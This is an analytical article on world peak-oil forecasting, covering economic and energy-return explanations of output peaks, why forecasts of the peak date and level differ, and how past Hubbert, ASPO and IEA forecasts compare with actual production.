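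Tight oil is the most likely reason the forecast was wrong. Benes and colleagues used past data to estimate how supply responds to price, and tight oil had hardly begun to affect world supply when they wrote. The model's price term could allow for more oil at a higher price, but not for a new technology that brought more oil at a lower price.

### Peaks that come from economics

A peak in output need not mean that geology has taken over. Stephen Holland showed this in 2008, in work that Brandt summarises. In the simplest version of Hotelling's theory, output from a known deposit only declines, whereas real output usually rises first. Holland listed four changes to the theory that can each produce a peak:

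- Demand grows, so owners save some oil for later.
- Technology lowers the cost of extraction.
- Companies have to find new deposits before they can use them.
- Production moves to new sites or to new kinds of oil.

An imaginary region shows how the second one works. It sells oil in three periods of about ten years each. The price of a barrel is $100 minus $10 for every Gb sold in that period. Money in the bank grows by 50% between periods. Extraction costs $60 a barrel at first. In some cases, a new method cuts this to $20 from the second period on, and the owners know this in advance.

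| Oil in the ground and later cost | First period | Second period | Third period | Total sold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10.5 Gb, cost stays at $60 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 10.5 |
| 10.5 Gb, cost falls to $20 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| 20 Gb, cost stays at $60 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 12.0 |
| 20 Gb, cost falls to $20 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 20.0 |

(Sales are in Gb.)

With 10.5 Gb of oil, the new method creates a peak in the second period. Owners hold back at first because the oil will soon be cheaper to extract. The price falls from $80 to $50 when output peaks, then rises to $65. Total output stays the same because the region would have sold all its oil anyway.

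If the region holds 20 Gb, the new method raises total extraction from 12 to 20 Gb. Without it, at a cost of $60, buyers want only 4 Gb per period, and 8 Gb stays in the ground. The same improvement in technology therefore changes only the timing of extraction where oil is scarce, but increases the URR where plenty of oil is too expensive to extract. Tight oil in the United States looks much more like the second case. Output from the first two periods is not enough to be sure which case applies, because sales rise sharply in both.

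The United States came close to an early peak for purely economic reasons. In the late 1950s, importers could land foreign crude on the East Coast for 60–70% less than US crude cost. US output stagnated until President Eisenhower made import limits compulsory in March 1959, then began to grow again. Cavallo thinks that without those limits US output would have peaked in 1957 instead of 1970 because it couldn't compete with imports. Hubbert's curve would then have been wrong by at least eight years, even though the amount of oil in the ground would have been the same.

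### What energy return adds

Some defenders of a physical limit think the main problem is the energy used to drill wells, make steel and pump oil, which a count of barrels leaves out. Energy return on investment (EROI) is the energy a source delivers divided by the energy used to get it. At an EROI of 20, a producer uses 5% of the energy obtained and society keeps 95%. Society keeps 80% at an EROI of 5, half at 2 and nothing at 1.

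Net energy can therefore peak before output does. If a region's output rises from 100 to 110 units while its EROI drops from 10 to 5, the energy left after extraction falls from 90 to 88 units, even though production grows by 10%. A higher price can make costly oil profitable, but it does not reduce the energy needed to extract it.

Nakaya and Matsushima (2025), in *Oil Peak and the Decline of Net Energy*, apply this idea to world oil. They use an extended EROI, which also counts the energy for refining, for transport, and for the vehicles and roads that people need to use the oil. Their model comes from ecology, where it describes predators and prey. Here the prey is the remaining oil, R, and the predator is the capital that exploits it, C:

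- Output = aRC
- Yearly change in capital = e × output − dC
- EROI = eaR/d

The constant a sets how fast capital extracts oil, e is the share of output that becomes new capital, and d is the rate at which capital wears out. More capital raises output, but higher output depletes the resource R faster. Eventually the decline in R outweighs the growth in capital, and output falls.

Nakaya and Matsushima fitted the constants to data from 1965 to 2012. World output in their model peaks around 2041, when only 37.5% of the URR has been produced. The extended EROI falls from about 2.5 in 1965 to 2.0 in 2010, and drops below 1 in 2081. The model starts with nearly 4,600 Gb of recoverable oil in 1965. Since the EROI is proportional to the oil that remains, about 1,800 Gb would still be in the ground in 2081. On this view, much of the oil counted in a high URR estimate would never supply net energy.

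The date is very uncertain. Changing one constant by 10% moves it by 10 to 20 years, and Nakaya and Matsushima acknowledge that the model is better at showing general behaviour than exact numbers. A more basic problem is that the three constants are fixed, so the EROI has to fall as oil runs down, and a better drilling method can't raise it. The model assumes that technology never offsets depletion, so its results aren't evidence for that assumption.

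The input data are also less physical than they seem. Part of the capital estimate relies on a historical series derived from energy prices and GDP. If OPEC restricts supply and the price jumps, such a measure can make oil look harder to extract even though nothing has changed underground. The estimate for vehicles and roads applies a US figure, 64% of the energy produced, to the whole world in every year.

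An EROI of 1 isn't a strict economic limit either, because people don't value all energy equally. Cars and aircraft need liquid fuel, and other kinds of energy can be much cheaper. At the 2025 US gas price, a company could burn three units of energy from gas to produce one unit of oil and still spend less on the gas than it earned from the oil. This would waste gas, and the oil would no longer be a net source of energy, but it would still count as oil output, which both Hubbert-style and economic forecasters try to predict.

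## Why the forecasts give different dates and levels

Forecasts of the world peak differ by decades. *The debate over Hubbert's Peak* (Al-Husseini, 2006) lists estimates published between 1969 and 2005, with URRs from 1,500 to almost 3,900 Gb and peak years from 1988 to after 2050. Forecasters who assume a higher URR usually expect a later peak, but not always. In 1978, Moody assumed a URR of 3,200 Gb and expected the peak in 2004. In 1983, Odell and Rosing assumed a lower URR of 3,000 Gb but expected the peak in 2025.

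Six assumptions account for most of the differences. Here is a rough size for each:

| Assumption | Change | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which liquids count | All liquids instead of conventional oil | Peak 2 to 20 years later and about 20 mb/d higher |
| URR | 3,000 Gb instead of 2,000 | Peak 17 years later and 9 mb/d higher |
| Decline after the peak | 7.5% a year, slowing to 5%, instead of 2% | Peak 21 years later and about 50 mb/d higher |
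| Undiscovered fields | Included instead of left out | About 9 mb/d more in 2030 and 19 mb/d more in 2040 |
| Persian Gulf output | Rises with demand instead of staying flat | 16–24 mb/d more in 2020 |
| Growth in demand | 1% a year instead of 2% | Peak 13 years later |

The effects overlap, so they can't simply be added together. Undiscovered oil, for instance, is also part of the URR.

### Which liquids each forecast includes

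Sources differ even on past output. For 2007, the Oil & Gas Journal gives 72.2 mb/d, BP 81.5, the EIA 84.4 and the IEA 85.5. *Comparison of global oil supply forecasts* (Bentley, Miller and colleagues, 2009) attributes most of this spread to the liquids that each source includes. Forecasters who start from different sources can therefore be 13 mb/d apart before they make any assumption about the future.

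The choice of which liquids to count always affects the level of the peak, but it may hardly affect the date. In April 2015 Laherrère expected conventional oil to peak at about 73 mb/d between 2015 and 2018, and all liquids to peak at about 94 mb/d around 2020. In his 2022 paper with Hall and Bentley, the two peaks are about twenty years apart. The dates differ greatly only if the forecaster expects the other liquids to keep growing faster than conventional oil declines.

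### How much difference the URR makes

By 2005 the world had produced roughly 1,000 Gb of oil, counting mainly conventional crude, and was producing about 27 Gb a year, or 74 mb/d. A logistic curve through that point needs a different growth constant k for each URR (U), because annual production, P = kQ(1 − Q/U), must equal 27 Gb when cumulative production Q is 1,000 Gb.

With a URR of 3,000 Gb, two-thirds of the oil remains, which is twice the amount already produced. So k is 27/(1,000 × 2/3), or 4.05% a year. The peak-date formula then gives ln 2/0.0405, or 17 years, and production at the peak is kU/4, or 30.4 Gb a year.

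| URR (Gb) | k (% a year) | Years until the peak | Peak (mb/d) | Growth in output today (% a year) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 5.4 | 0 | 74 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 4.05 | 17 | 83 | 1.35 |
| 4,000 | 3.6 | 30 | 99 | 1.8 |

The highest URR leaves three times as much remaining oil as the lowest, but raises peak production by only a third. Other calculations give a similar spacing of dates. Bartlett's curves for the same three URRs peak in 2004, 2019 and 2030, and Al-Husseini concludes that an error of 200 Gb in the URR moves the peak by about three years.

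Today's growth rate is easy to measure, but using it with the last column of the table to find the right URR gives contradictory results. World output was growing by slightly less than 2% a year in the late 1990s, which implies a URR of about 4,000 Gb. Conventional output was then flat from 2005 to 2014, which implies a URR of about twice what the world had produced by then. The amount of oil underground can't explain such a change. Growth also depends on demand, prices and quotas.

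Most of the disagreement about the URR of conventional oil concerns reserve growth and undiscovered fields. Bentley and colleagues estimate the combined uncertainty from these two at about 1,100 Gb, which would shift the peak by 16 or 17 years under Al-Husseini's rule. Estimates of existing reserves differ by only about 210 Gb, or three years, excluding Campbell's very low figure.

People who agree on how much oil is underground can still disagree about the URR. The EIA's slide presentation *Long Term World Oil Supply* (2000) illustrates this with a hypothetical world that has 6,000 Gb in its reservoirs. In that world, companies would recover 30% of the oil if Campbell and Laherrère's URR of 1,800 Gb were right, and half if the USGS figure of about 3,000 Gb were. Much of the difference between the two estimates could then come from different expectations about technology and prices.

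### How steeply output falls after the peak

The shape of the curve can matter as much as the URR. *Long-Term World Oil Supply Scenarios*, by Wood, Long and Morehouse, explains the forecast the EIA made in 2000 for conventional crude. In this forecast, world output grows by 2% a year until the R/P ratio falls to 10, and the ratio then stays at 10. With the mean USGS estimate of the URR, 3,003 Gb, output peaks in 2037 at 53.2 Gb a year, or 146 mb/d.

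The EIA slides on the same work also show a gentler decline. If output grows by 2% a year before the peak and falls by 2% a year after it, the same 3,003 Gb gives a peak in 2016. By a rough calculation, that peak is about 96 mb/d.

The area under each curve has to be 3,003 Gb. A slow decline from 96 mb/d uses about 1,750 Gb, so it must begin when only about 42% of the oil is gone. A steep decline uses much less, even from a higher peak, so output can keep growing until nearly three-quarters of the oil is gone.

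Assuming the steeper decline postpones the peak by 21 years. Keeping R/P at 10 but raising the URR by 1,648 Gb, from the low USGS estimate of 2,248 Gb to the high one of 3,896 Gb, postpones it by the same amount, from 2026 to 2047.

If companies added nothing to their reserves, as in Brandt's simplified version, an R/P ratio of 10 would mean that output falls by 10% a year. In the EIA's scenario they still add some, so output falls by 7.5% a year at first and by 5% a year later.

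Wood and colleagues chose this ratio because the United States had kept its own between 8 and 12 for fifty years. But US output fell by only about 1.7% a year between 1970 and 2008 while the ratio stayed in that range, because American companies kept replacing most of the reserves they used. If R/P stays at 10 and output falls by a fraction d each year, additions to reserves must equal a fraction 1 − 10d of output. At the American rate of decline, companies replace 83% of what they produce. In the world scenario, they replace 25% just after the peak and 50% later.

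The ratio is also a poor guide to whether a region's output is growing or falling. It was around 12 in the United States in the 1940s and 1950s, when output was still growing. Bentley and colleagues show that the ratio was flat or rising slightly in the United States, Britain and Norway after 2000, while output and reserves were both falling.

Some regions, such as Western Europe, decline as fast as the EIA's scenario requires, but Brandt's median decline rate was only 2.6% a year, and the world's regions are unlikely to start declining at the same time. A 2037 peak is therefore probably too late for a URR of 3,003 Gb and 2% growth.

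The EIA slides also include a more realistic version, in which growth slows gradually before the peak and the decline builds up to 5% a year. This rounded peak comes seven years earlier, in about 2030, and at a lower level.

*How reasonable are oil production scenarios from public agencies?* treats the scenarios shaped by this choice as the basis of the agencies' later optimism about 2030, for which the EIA expected 103 mb/d of conventional crude and NGLs.

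Bentley and colleagues found the same trade-off with more moderate numbers. They assumed that output grows by 1.3% a year from 85 mb/d in 2007 and that the URR is 2,800 Gb. The peak then comes in about 2013 with a 2% decline, in 2027 with a 4% decline, and in about 2033 with a 6% decline.

### Fields that nobody has found or developed

A barrel adds the same amount to the URR whether it comes from a field that is already producing or from one that explorers will find in 2040, but its effect on the date of the peak is very different in the two cases. New fields can postpone the peak only if companies bring them into production before the older fields have declined too far.

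Companies can leave even known fields undeveloped for decades. Bentley and colleagues cite BP's analysis of a commercial database, which found 231 Gb of 2P reserves in fields that companies had not brought into production by the end of 2007. Explorers had discovered 64 Gb of this more than thirty years earlier. Some of these fields are too small, remote or complicated to be worth developing, but nobody seems to have worked out how many.

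Richard Miller, who co-wrote the comparison, built a model that calculates the most oil the industry could produce if companies developed every known field promptly. It gives more capacity than the world needs for over a decade, which he and his co-authors consider improbable. Yet output still peaks between 2013 and 2017, or in 2019 with unlimited investment. Faster development raises output in the early years but uses the oil up sooner.

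Estimates of undiscovered oil range from Campbell's 114 Gb to about 780 Gb, which is the USGS figure minus discoveries up to 2008. The difference equals about 23 years of world output at the 2007 rate. Part of it comes from definitions, since Campbell excludes deepwater and polar fields, where explorers still expect to find a lot of oil.

Forecasters who agree on how much oil can be recovered may still disagree about how fast it can be produced. A European Union study from 2003 assumed a URR of 4,500 Gb, with the share of reserves produced each year depending on the price. Its forecast reached 120 mb/d in 2030 without a peak. Bentley and colleagues object that the study did not account for how quickly regions can raise their output. This objection is stronger than calling the URR too high, because it would apply even if all 4,500 Gb existed.

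### Output from the Persian Gulf

The OPEC members in the Middle East account for more than half of the gap between some well-known forecasts. Dittmar compares the IEA's outlooks of 2001 and 2006 with forecasts from the Association for the Study of Peak Oil (ASPO), a network of resource-based forecasters. The IEA's 2001 outlook forecast 93 million barrels per day (mb/d) of conventional oil for 2020, while ASPO forecast 51.5 mb/d. These countries account for 24.4 mb/d of that 41.5 mb/d difference. In the forecasts from 2006, they account for 15.5 mb/d of a 28.5 mb/d difference.

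The IEA's forecasters estimated world demand and expected the Gulf to supply much of the growth. In the 2001 outlook, they therefore forecast Gulf output of 46.7 mb/d by 2020, about double the region's 2005 output. ASPO's forecasters expected it to stay close to 20 mb/d.

The Gulf states may well have had enough oil to meet the higher forecast, at least for some time, so much of the gap between the forecasts probably comes from different guesses about how much oil their governments would choose to sell.

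### Whether demand or supply sets the pace

Slower growth in demand postpones a supply peak because the oil lasts longer. In the EIA's scenarios with 3,003 Gb of oil, cutting growth from 2% to 1% a year moves the peak from 2037 to 2050, while raising it to 3% brings the peak forward to 2030. The 13-year delay from slower growth is longer than the ten-year delay from adding another 900 Gb of oil.

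In 1977, Hubbert described two paths for world oil output, using a URR of 2,000 Gb for both. Output would peak in 1996 if it followed an unconstrained logistic curve, but if it stayed flat, the plateau could last until 2035. The dates differ by almost forty years only because he assumed a different rate of oil use for each path.

Forecasters may predict a late peak because they expect high prices or weak economic growth to hold back consumption, so a late date isn't always optimistic. Leif Magne Meling of the Norwegian oil company StatoilHydro, for example, put the peak in 2028 but expected supply to fall short of demand from 2011, 17 years before output stopped growing.

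Economic forecasters usually predict no period of shortage, because the price in their models adjusts until supply equals demand. According to the EIA's *Does the world have enough oil to meet our future needs?*, supply is sufficient through 2050 in every case of the agency's 2023 outlook, including those with high economic growth, but this result follows largely from the method.

### Three forecasts from 2015

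Dittmar compared his forecast for conventional oil with two others from the same year: Laherrère's, which uses Hubbert curves, and the IEA's. He rescaled the IEA's figures to match the EIA data he used for the starting point of 71 mb/d in 2014.

| Forecast of conventional oil | 2020 | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laherrère | 72 | 65 | – | 35 |
| Dittmar | 66 | 50 | – | 33 |
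| IEA, full forecast | roughly level | roughly level | roughly level | – |
| IEA, existing and known fields only | 70 | 62 | 52 | – |

(All figures are in mb/d.)

The two resource-based forecasts are 15 mb/d apart in 2030 but almost meet by 2050. Dittmar attributes most of the difference to the Persian Gulf, where Laherrère expected output to rise and he expected it to stay flat. For all liquids, the difference in 2030 is only 8.5 mb/d, with Laherrère at 88 and Dittmar at 79.5. Dittmar allowed for more NGLs, tight oil and other liquids, which offsets part of their disagreement about conventional oil.

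The IEA's full forecast stays near its starting level. Without new fields, most of which have yet to be discovered, forecast output falls to 62 mb/d in 2030 and 52 mb/d in 2040. If the full forecast stays at about 71 mb/d, new fields must supply roughly 9 mb/d in 2030 and 19 mb/d in 2040. The IEA and the resource-based forecasters therefore agreed that known fields could not keep output level, but disagreed about how much new fields would add.

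The lower IEA figures are similar to Laherrère's partly by coincidence. Laherrère's URR includes an allowance for undiscovered oil, so his 65 mb/d in 2030 comes from known and undiscovered fields together. The IEA forecast almost as much from known fields alone, so it was more optimistic about those fields too. Dittmar is therefore only partly right to take the lower IEA figures as a sign that the forecasts are close.

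Dittmar also finds it odd that the IEA projected a 3.9% annual decline in output from existing fields, when it had itself estimated the average decline at about 6%. If output from all these fields fell by 6% a year, they would produce about 11 mb/d less in 2030 than the IEA projected. But the 6% applies to older fields, and output from some existing fields is still rising or level. If two-thirds of output came from fields declining by 6% a year and the rest stayed level, the total would fall by 4% in the first year. The two rates are therefore compatible at first, although the lower one becomes harder to defend as more fields pass their peak.

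### Fourteen forecasts side by side

Bentley and colleagues compared fourteen forecasts made before 2009. In nine, physical limits on supply cause a peak before 2030. The other five have no such limit before then, though in Shell's two scenarios oil output peaks because demand falls.

| Forecaster | URR (Gb) | Peak | Output in 2030 (mb/d) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LBST, a German consultancy | 1,840 | 2006 | 39 |
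| Campbell | 2,425 | 2008 | 57 |
| Uppsala University | – | 2008–2018 | 67 |
| Peak Oil Consulting | – | 2011–2013 | 65 |
| Miller | 2,800 | 2013–2017 | 92 |
| Energyfiles | 2,685 | 2017 | 79 |
| Total | – | 2020 | 93 |
| BGR, a German federal institute | 2,979 | about 2020 | – |
| Meling, StatoilHydro | 3,149 | 2028 | 94 |
| Shell | – | about 2020 or 2030 | 86 or 91 |
| ExxonMobil | 3,345 | none by 2030 | 105 |
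| IEA | 3,577 | none by 2030 | 106 |
| EIA | – | none by 2030 | 110 |
| OPEC | 3,345 | none by 2030 | 114 |

The forecasters count slightly different sets of liquids. Miller leaves out natural gas liquids, for instance, while OPEC's figure for 2030 includes biofuels and fuels made from coal and gas. These differences are too small to explain why the highest forecast output is almost three times the lowest.

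Differences in URR explain much of the spread in dates. Meling's forecast has a URR about 1,300 Gb higher than LBST's and a peak 22 years later. That is 3.4 years for every 200 Gb, close to Al-Husseini's rule, even though the forecasters used quite different methods. Several added up individual fields or countries without choosing a world URR in advance.

The forecast levels for 2030 depend more on the rate of decline after the peak than on the date of the peak. Energyfiles and Total put the peak only three years apart, in 2017 and 2020, but their figures for 2030 differ by 14 mb/d. Output falls by 2–3% a year in the Energyfiles forecast and by 0.2% a year in Total's. LBST's forecast has the earliest peak and one of the steepest declines, so its figure for 2030 is very low.

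The comparison stops at 2030, which makes the forecasts with and without a peak look more different than they are. OPEC's URR is less than 200 Gb above Meling's. By the three-year rule, the extra oil would delay Meling's peak only from 2028 to about 2031. OPEC's forecasters may have expected a peak a few years after 2030, or a steep decline later, but they did not have to specify which because their forecast ended before either would occur.

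In the growth path that Bentley and colleagues used, output grows by 1.3% a year until 2030. It then has to fall by about 3% a year if the URR is 3,345 Gb, or by about 5% a year if the URR is 2,800 Gb. Neither rate of decline is impossible, so a forecast of growth up to 2030 doesn't require an enormous URR, but it does require either a fairly high one or a fairly steep decline after 2030.

Bentley and colleagues thought a peak in conventional oil production was very likely before 2030 and probable before 2020. They also complained that many forecasters on both sides did not state all their assumptions. The table supports this complaint, since five of the fourteen forecasts have no URR.

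### When supply and demand peaks coincide

Resource-based and economic forecasters can also reach similar dates for different reasons. Laherrère and colleagues estimated URR with Hubbert linearization and assumed that output peaks when roughly half the oil has been produced. They got a peak in 2019 for conventional oil, with a URR of 2,500 Gb, and one around 2040 for all liquids, with a URR of 5,000 Gb. They note that these peaks roughly match those in the IEA's 2021 stated policies scenario, where falling demand is the main cause. Their dates differ sharply from the EIA's.

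The date for all liquids is approximate even under their own assumptions. The running total used earlier puts cumulative world production at about 1,690 Gb by the end of 2024. At 100–105 mb/d, that total would reach half of 5,000 Gb in about 2046. The date would be closer to 2040 if past production included more liquids or if output peaked slightly before the halfway point.

The agreement with the IEA doesn't confirm either forecast. The IEA's peak comes from policy and technology, so it wouldn't change if geologists doubled their estimate of the URR. Dropping government support for electric vehicles would likewise have little effect on the supply peak. The forecasts are also further apart now. In the IEA's 2025 edition, demand peaks around 2030 under stated policies, about ten years before the supply limit for all liquids. Under current policies, demand is still rising in 2050, so the supply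 limit would come first.

If output falls, the price helps identify the cause but isn't enough by itself. Suppose demand has fallen, but OPEC cuts its output further and drives the price up. The higher price then suggests a shortage, but depletion didn't cause it. Idle capacity distinguishes this case from a real supply peak. After an OPEC cut, the Gulf states could raise output within months, whereas in a supply peak almost every well is already producing as much as it can.

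It is harder to tell whether output is falling because of depletion or too little investment. Companies that expect demand to peak may stop developing new fields too early. Since output falls by about 8% a year without investment, supply could then shrink faster than demand. Prices would rise and no capacity would be idle, as if oil were running short. Only the response to several years of high prices distinguishes the two causes. If companies start new projects and output recovers, the cause was too little investment. Tight oil output could respond within a year or two, but a new conventional field takes almost twenty.

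High prices also change demand. A shortage that lasts for years gives drivers a reason to buy electric cars, and many won't go back to petrol when oil gets cheaper. A supply peak can therefore turn into a demand peak, ending with low prices and idle wells. Someone who looked only at the last few years would blame demand, but prices from before output fell would show that supply had tightened first.

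## How the forecasts compare with what happened

Many forecasters named a peak year that has now passed, so anyone can check their forecasts against actual output. The result depends a good deal on the criteria used, and it is easier to be fair if those are chosen before making the comparison.

A forecast should be compared with production figures for the same category of oil, whether conventional oil or all liquids. Conventional oil here means crude and condensate, excluding North American tight oil and oil sands, as Dittmar defines it. The date and level of a predicted peak should be judged separately, because a forecaster can get the year right and still be wrong by half about output.

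Some forecasts, such as Dittmar's, estimate the most that producers could deliver. Output well above that limit counts against the forecast, but output kept below it by a war or a recession doesn't. Economic forecasters project actual output, so errors in either direction count against them. The IEA's older outlooks centred on a reference case, which is closer to a prediction than its current set of scenarios.

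### Hubbert's world peak

Hubbert published his first world curve in 1956 and two more in 1969. The figures come from *World peak oil production still years away* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2011) and Bentley and Boyle's *Global oil depletion* (2008), a survey of world forecasts.

| Year of forecast | URR (Gb) | Peak year | Output at the peak (mb/d) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1956 | 1,250 | about 2000 | 34 |
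| 1969, lower URR | 1,350 | 1990 | 65 |
| 1969, higher URR | 2,100 | 2000 | 103 |

Conventional output averaged about 68 mb/d between 2000 and 2002. The peak in the 1956 forecast was half that level, and the peak in the higher 1969 forecast was 50% above actual output. Both curves peak in the same year, although the 1969 peak is three times as high.

The 1956 forecast was already too low by 1973, when world crude output reached 55.7 mb/d, according to the EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* (2018). Its URR estimate was also far too low, since cumulative production of conventional oil passed 1,250 Gb around 2015. The higher 1969 curve was more accurate about the date. Conventional output stopped growing in about 2005, only five years after the predicted peak, but at a level about 30 mb/d below the one Hubbert predicted.

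His 1977 forecast of a peak in 1996 was wrong for a different reason, as was a 1979 forecast by Harry Warman of BP that output outside the communist countries would peak around 1985. Bentley and Boyle defend both men's estimates of the URR and attribute the errors to the assumption that demand would keep growing freely. Instead, consumers cut back after the price shocks of the 1970s. Persian Gulf output fell from 20.7 mb/d in 1973 to 9.6 mb/d in 1985, which left a great deal of oil in the ground for later. This is a good defence of the resource estimates but not of the dates, because forecasting a peak year also requires forecasting demand.

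Other forecasts from that time gave similar dates. The World Bank expected a plateau around the turn of the century, with a URR of 1,900 Gb. Shell said in 1979 that output would reach a plateau within 25 years. This was almost exactly right for conventional oil, though Shell did not publish the data behind its forecast.

### The 1998 forecast

Campbell and Laherrère expected crude output to peak at about 71 mb/d around 2005. Dittmar puts actual conventional output in 2005 at 72.2 mb/d, and it has grown little since.

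The forecasters correctly predicted that output would stop growing, but they expected it to then fall by 2–3% a year, to about 60 mb/d by 2015. Instead, it plateaued and was still 71 mb/d in 2014.

Dittmar also credits them with predicting the end of oil below $30 a barrel. The IEA's 2001 outlook, by contrast, forecast that output would grow by 2% a year at such prices. The price climbed to about $100 by 2008 and mostly stayed between $50 and $100 afterwards. Producers delivered less oil than the IEA expected, at two to four times the price it had assumed, which is consistent with supply being harder to expand than its forecasters thought.

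The IEA itself briefly made a resource-based forecast. In its 1998 outlook, as Bentley and Boyle recount, it assumed a URR of 2,300 Gb and calculated that conventional output would peak in 2014, which falls in the middle of the plateau. Two years later the agency adopted the much higher USGS estimate and forecast no peak before 2020.

### ASPO and the IEA

Dittmar compares two sets of forecasts from the IEA with two from ASPO, the network of resource-based forecasters. The table shows each set's forecast for 2015. The errors are relative to output in 2014, the latest year for which he had data.

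| Forecast for 2015 | All liquids | Error | Conventional oil | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IEA, 2001 | 105 | +12 | 86 | +15 |
| IEA, 2006 | 99 | +6 | 80 | +9 |
| ASPO, 2001 | 75 | −18 | 61.5 | −9.5 |
| ASPO, 2006 | 85 | −8 | 66 | −5 |
| Actual output (2014) | 93 | – | 71 | – |

(All figures are in mb/d.)

Both times, ASPO's forecast was closer for conventional oil and the IEA's was closer for all liquids, so each can claim to have been more accurate depending on which measure is used.

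The IEA did better on all liquids partly by luck. It forecast 19 mb/d from NGLs, tight oil and other liquids besides conventional oil, and the world produced 22. This underestimate offset part of its much larger error on conventional oil.

Part of the error in ASPO's forecasts also comes from their starting point. The 2001 forecast put conventional output in 2005 at 66 mb/d, already 6 mb/d too low, probably in part because Campbell's definition excludes deepwater, heavy and polar oil. Comparing changes in output instead of levels removes most of this error. Conventional output fell by about 1 mb/d between 2005 and the end of the test. Both ASPO forecasts predicted a fall of 4.5 mb/d, while the IEA predicted a rise of 12 mb/d in its 2001 forecast and 9 mb/d in its 2006 forecast. By this measure, ASPO's forecasts for conventional oil were far more accurate than the IEA's. For all liquids, the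 two 2001 forecasts were about equally bad, and ASPO's 2006 forecast was the best of the four.

ASPO's record gets worse over a longer period. In 2006 it expected 75 mb/d of all liquids in 2020, and the IEA expected 106. World demand was 97.9 mb/d in 2019, the last year before the pandemic, according to S&P Global's *Key oil market forecasts from the IEA's 2020 World Energy Outlook* (2020). Compared with that figure, ASPO's forecast was about 23 mb/d too low and the IEA's about 8 too high. World supply reached 106 mb/d in 2025, five years later than the IEA expected.

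Most other economic forecasts for 2020 were also too high. Bentley and Boyle's list includes 100 mb/d from Shell's scenario, 102 from a European Union study, 109 from the US Department of Energy and 114 from ExxonMobil. Only a World Energy Council study, at 90 mb/d, was clearly too low. These forecasters counted slightly different liquids, but several came closer than anyone in ASPO did.

### Where the regional errors were

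The forecasts have larger errors for individual regions than the world totals show. The row for the rest of the world is the world total minus the four named regions.

| Conventional oil in 2015 | IEA, 2001 | IEA, 2006 | ASPO, 2001 | ASPO, 2006 | Actual (2014) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OECD Europe | 4.5 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Russia | 7.5 | 10.6 | 5.5 | 6.9 | 10.1 |
| China | 2.8 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
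| Middle East OPEC | 37 | 25.7 | 23.3 | 19 | 25 |
| Rest of the world | 34 | 37 | 28 | 36 | 29 |

(All figures are in mb/d.)

ASPO's 2001 forecast for Europe was exactly right fourteen years later. The method suited Europe well because companies had explored the North Sea thoroughly, published good data and produced oil as fast as they could.

ASPO's forecasts for 2014 were little more than half of actual output for Russia and about half for China. The IEA's 2001 forecast was also too low for both countries. Its 2006 forecast was close for Russia, probably because Russian output had recovered strongly in the meantime. Neither country's output has declined much since 2014. *Record High February World Oil Production* (Ovi, 2026), a summary of EIA data, gives February 2026 output as 10.0 mb/d for Russia and 4.4 mb/d for China. In 2006, ASPO forecast that they would produce 5.7 and 1.7 mb/d in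 2020.

Dittmar suggests that bad reserve data caused these errors and that the method itself may be sound. That may be true, but forecasters will have to work with bad data for most of the world's oil for a long time.

The IEA's 2001 forecast for Middle East production was 12 million barrels a day (mb/d) too high, and the agency lowered its forecasts for the region in later editions. According to Resilience's *An analysis of World Energy Outlook 2012*, the long-term forecast for Saudi Arabia was 22.5 mb/d in the 2004 edition. The forecast for Saudi production in 2030 was 15.6 mb/d in the 2006 edition and 11.4 mb/d in the 2012 edition.

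The world totals in the 2006 forecasts make them look more accurate than they were. ASPO's forecast was almost 12 mb/d too low for the four named regions combined and about 7 mb/d too high elsewhere, so its world total was only 5 mb/d too low. The IEA's forecast was within 1 mb/d for the four regions combined but 8 mb/d too high elsewhere. War explains some of the overestimates elsewhere, since Libya alone was producing about 1 mb/d less than before its war. Differences in how ASPO and the IEA classify heavy and deepwater oil may explain some of the rest.

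### An eleven-year check of a Hubbert-style model

Hallock and colleagues had run their model with 36 combinations of settings, and they compared the results with actual oil output from 2002 to 2012 to see which came closest. They first updated the data for 2001, the starting year, which raised the figure for world output that year by 5.7%.

| | Narrower definition | Broader definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
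| Actual peak | 2005, 67.0 mb/d | 2005, 70.5 mb/d |
| Peak in the best run | 2004, 65.4 mb/d | 2011, 69.9 mb/d |
| Error in 2012, best run with a URR of 1,900 Gb | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Error in 2012, best run with a URR of 2,900 Gb | 20% | 13% |
| Countries that best fit the lowest URR | 30 of 46 | 26 of 46 |

(The narrower definition leaves out heavy, polar and most deepwater oil.)

Only the model runs that assumed the lowest ultimately recoverable resource (URR) stayed close to actual output. Hallock and colleagues concluded that the data had largely settled the debate over how much conventional oil the world can produce in practice.

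The fit is impressive but is weaker evidence than it appears, because some of the 36 runs were likely to come close and nobody had picked the best ones in advance. The two best runs both combined the lowest URR with fast growth in demand, a decline that starts when half the oil is gone, and a limit of 5% or 7.5% on yearly growth in any country. Raising that limit to 15% and starting the decline at 60% gives a forecast for 2012 that is about 40% too high under the narrower definition, an error as large as in the runs with twice the URR. The best runs were also too high for some countries and too low for others, and these errors happened to balance.

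A deeper problem with inferring a URR from this test is that the model assumes countries raise output to meet demand until they near the threshold for decline. A government that holds oil back will therefore appear to have less of it. Hallock and colleagues found that output in several Gulf states fitted a URR even lower than the lowest value they modelled. They took this as support for those who doubt the reported reserves, but quotas would produce the same result.

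They answer that the oil price more than tripled during the test. If much more conventional oil had been available, they argue, companies would have developed it faster. This argument is strong for countries where private companies decide how much to drill, but weaker for the Gulf, where governments can earn more by selling less.

### How accurate the IEA has been

Wachtmeister, Henke and Höök (2018), in *Oil projections in retrospect*, compared the IEA's projections from 2000 to 2016 with later data. They measured the average size of the error in percent, ignoring its direction, for projections five years ahead:

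| What the IEA projected | Average error after five years |
| --- | --- |
| World oil supply | 4% |
| Conventional oil outside OPEC | 4.8% |
| OPEC output | 8.9% |
| Unconventional oil | 37% |
| Oil price | 37% |

The error in the world total is the smallest because errors in its parts cancelled out. Over the years the IEA mainly lowered its projections for OPEC and raised those for tight oil. Wachtmeister and colleagues name tight oil, OPEC and new technology as the areas that most need work.

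The size of the price error also matters, because a forecaster can predict the quantity of oil almost correctly and still badly misjudge how hard it was to produce.

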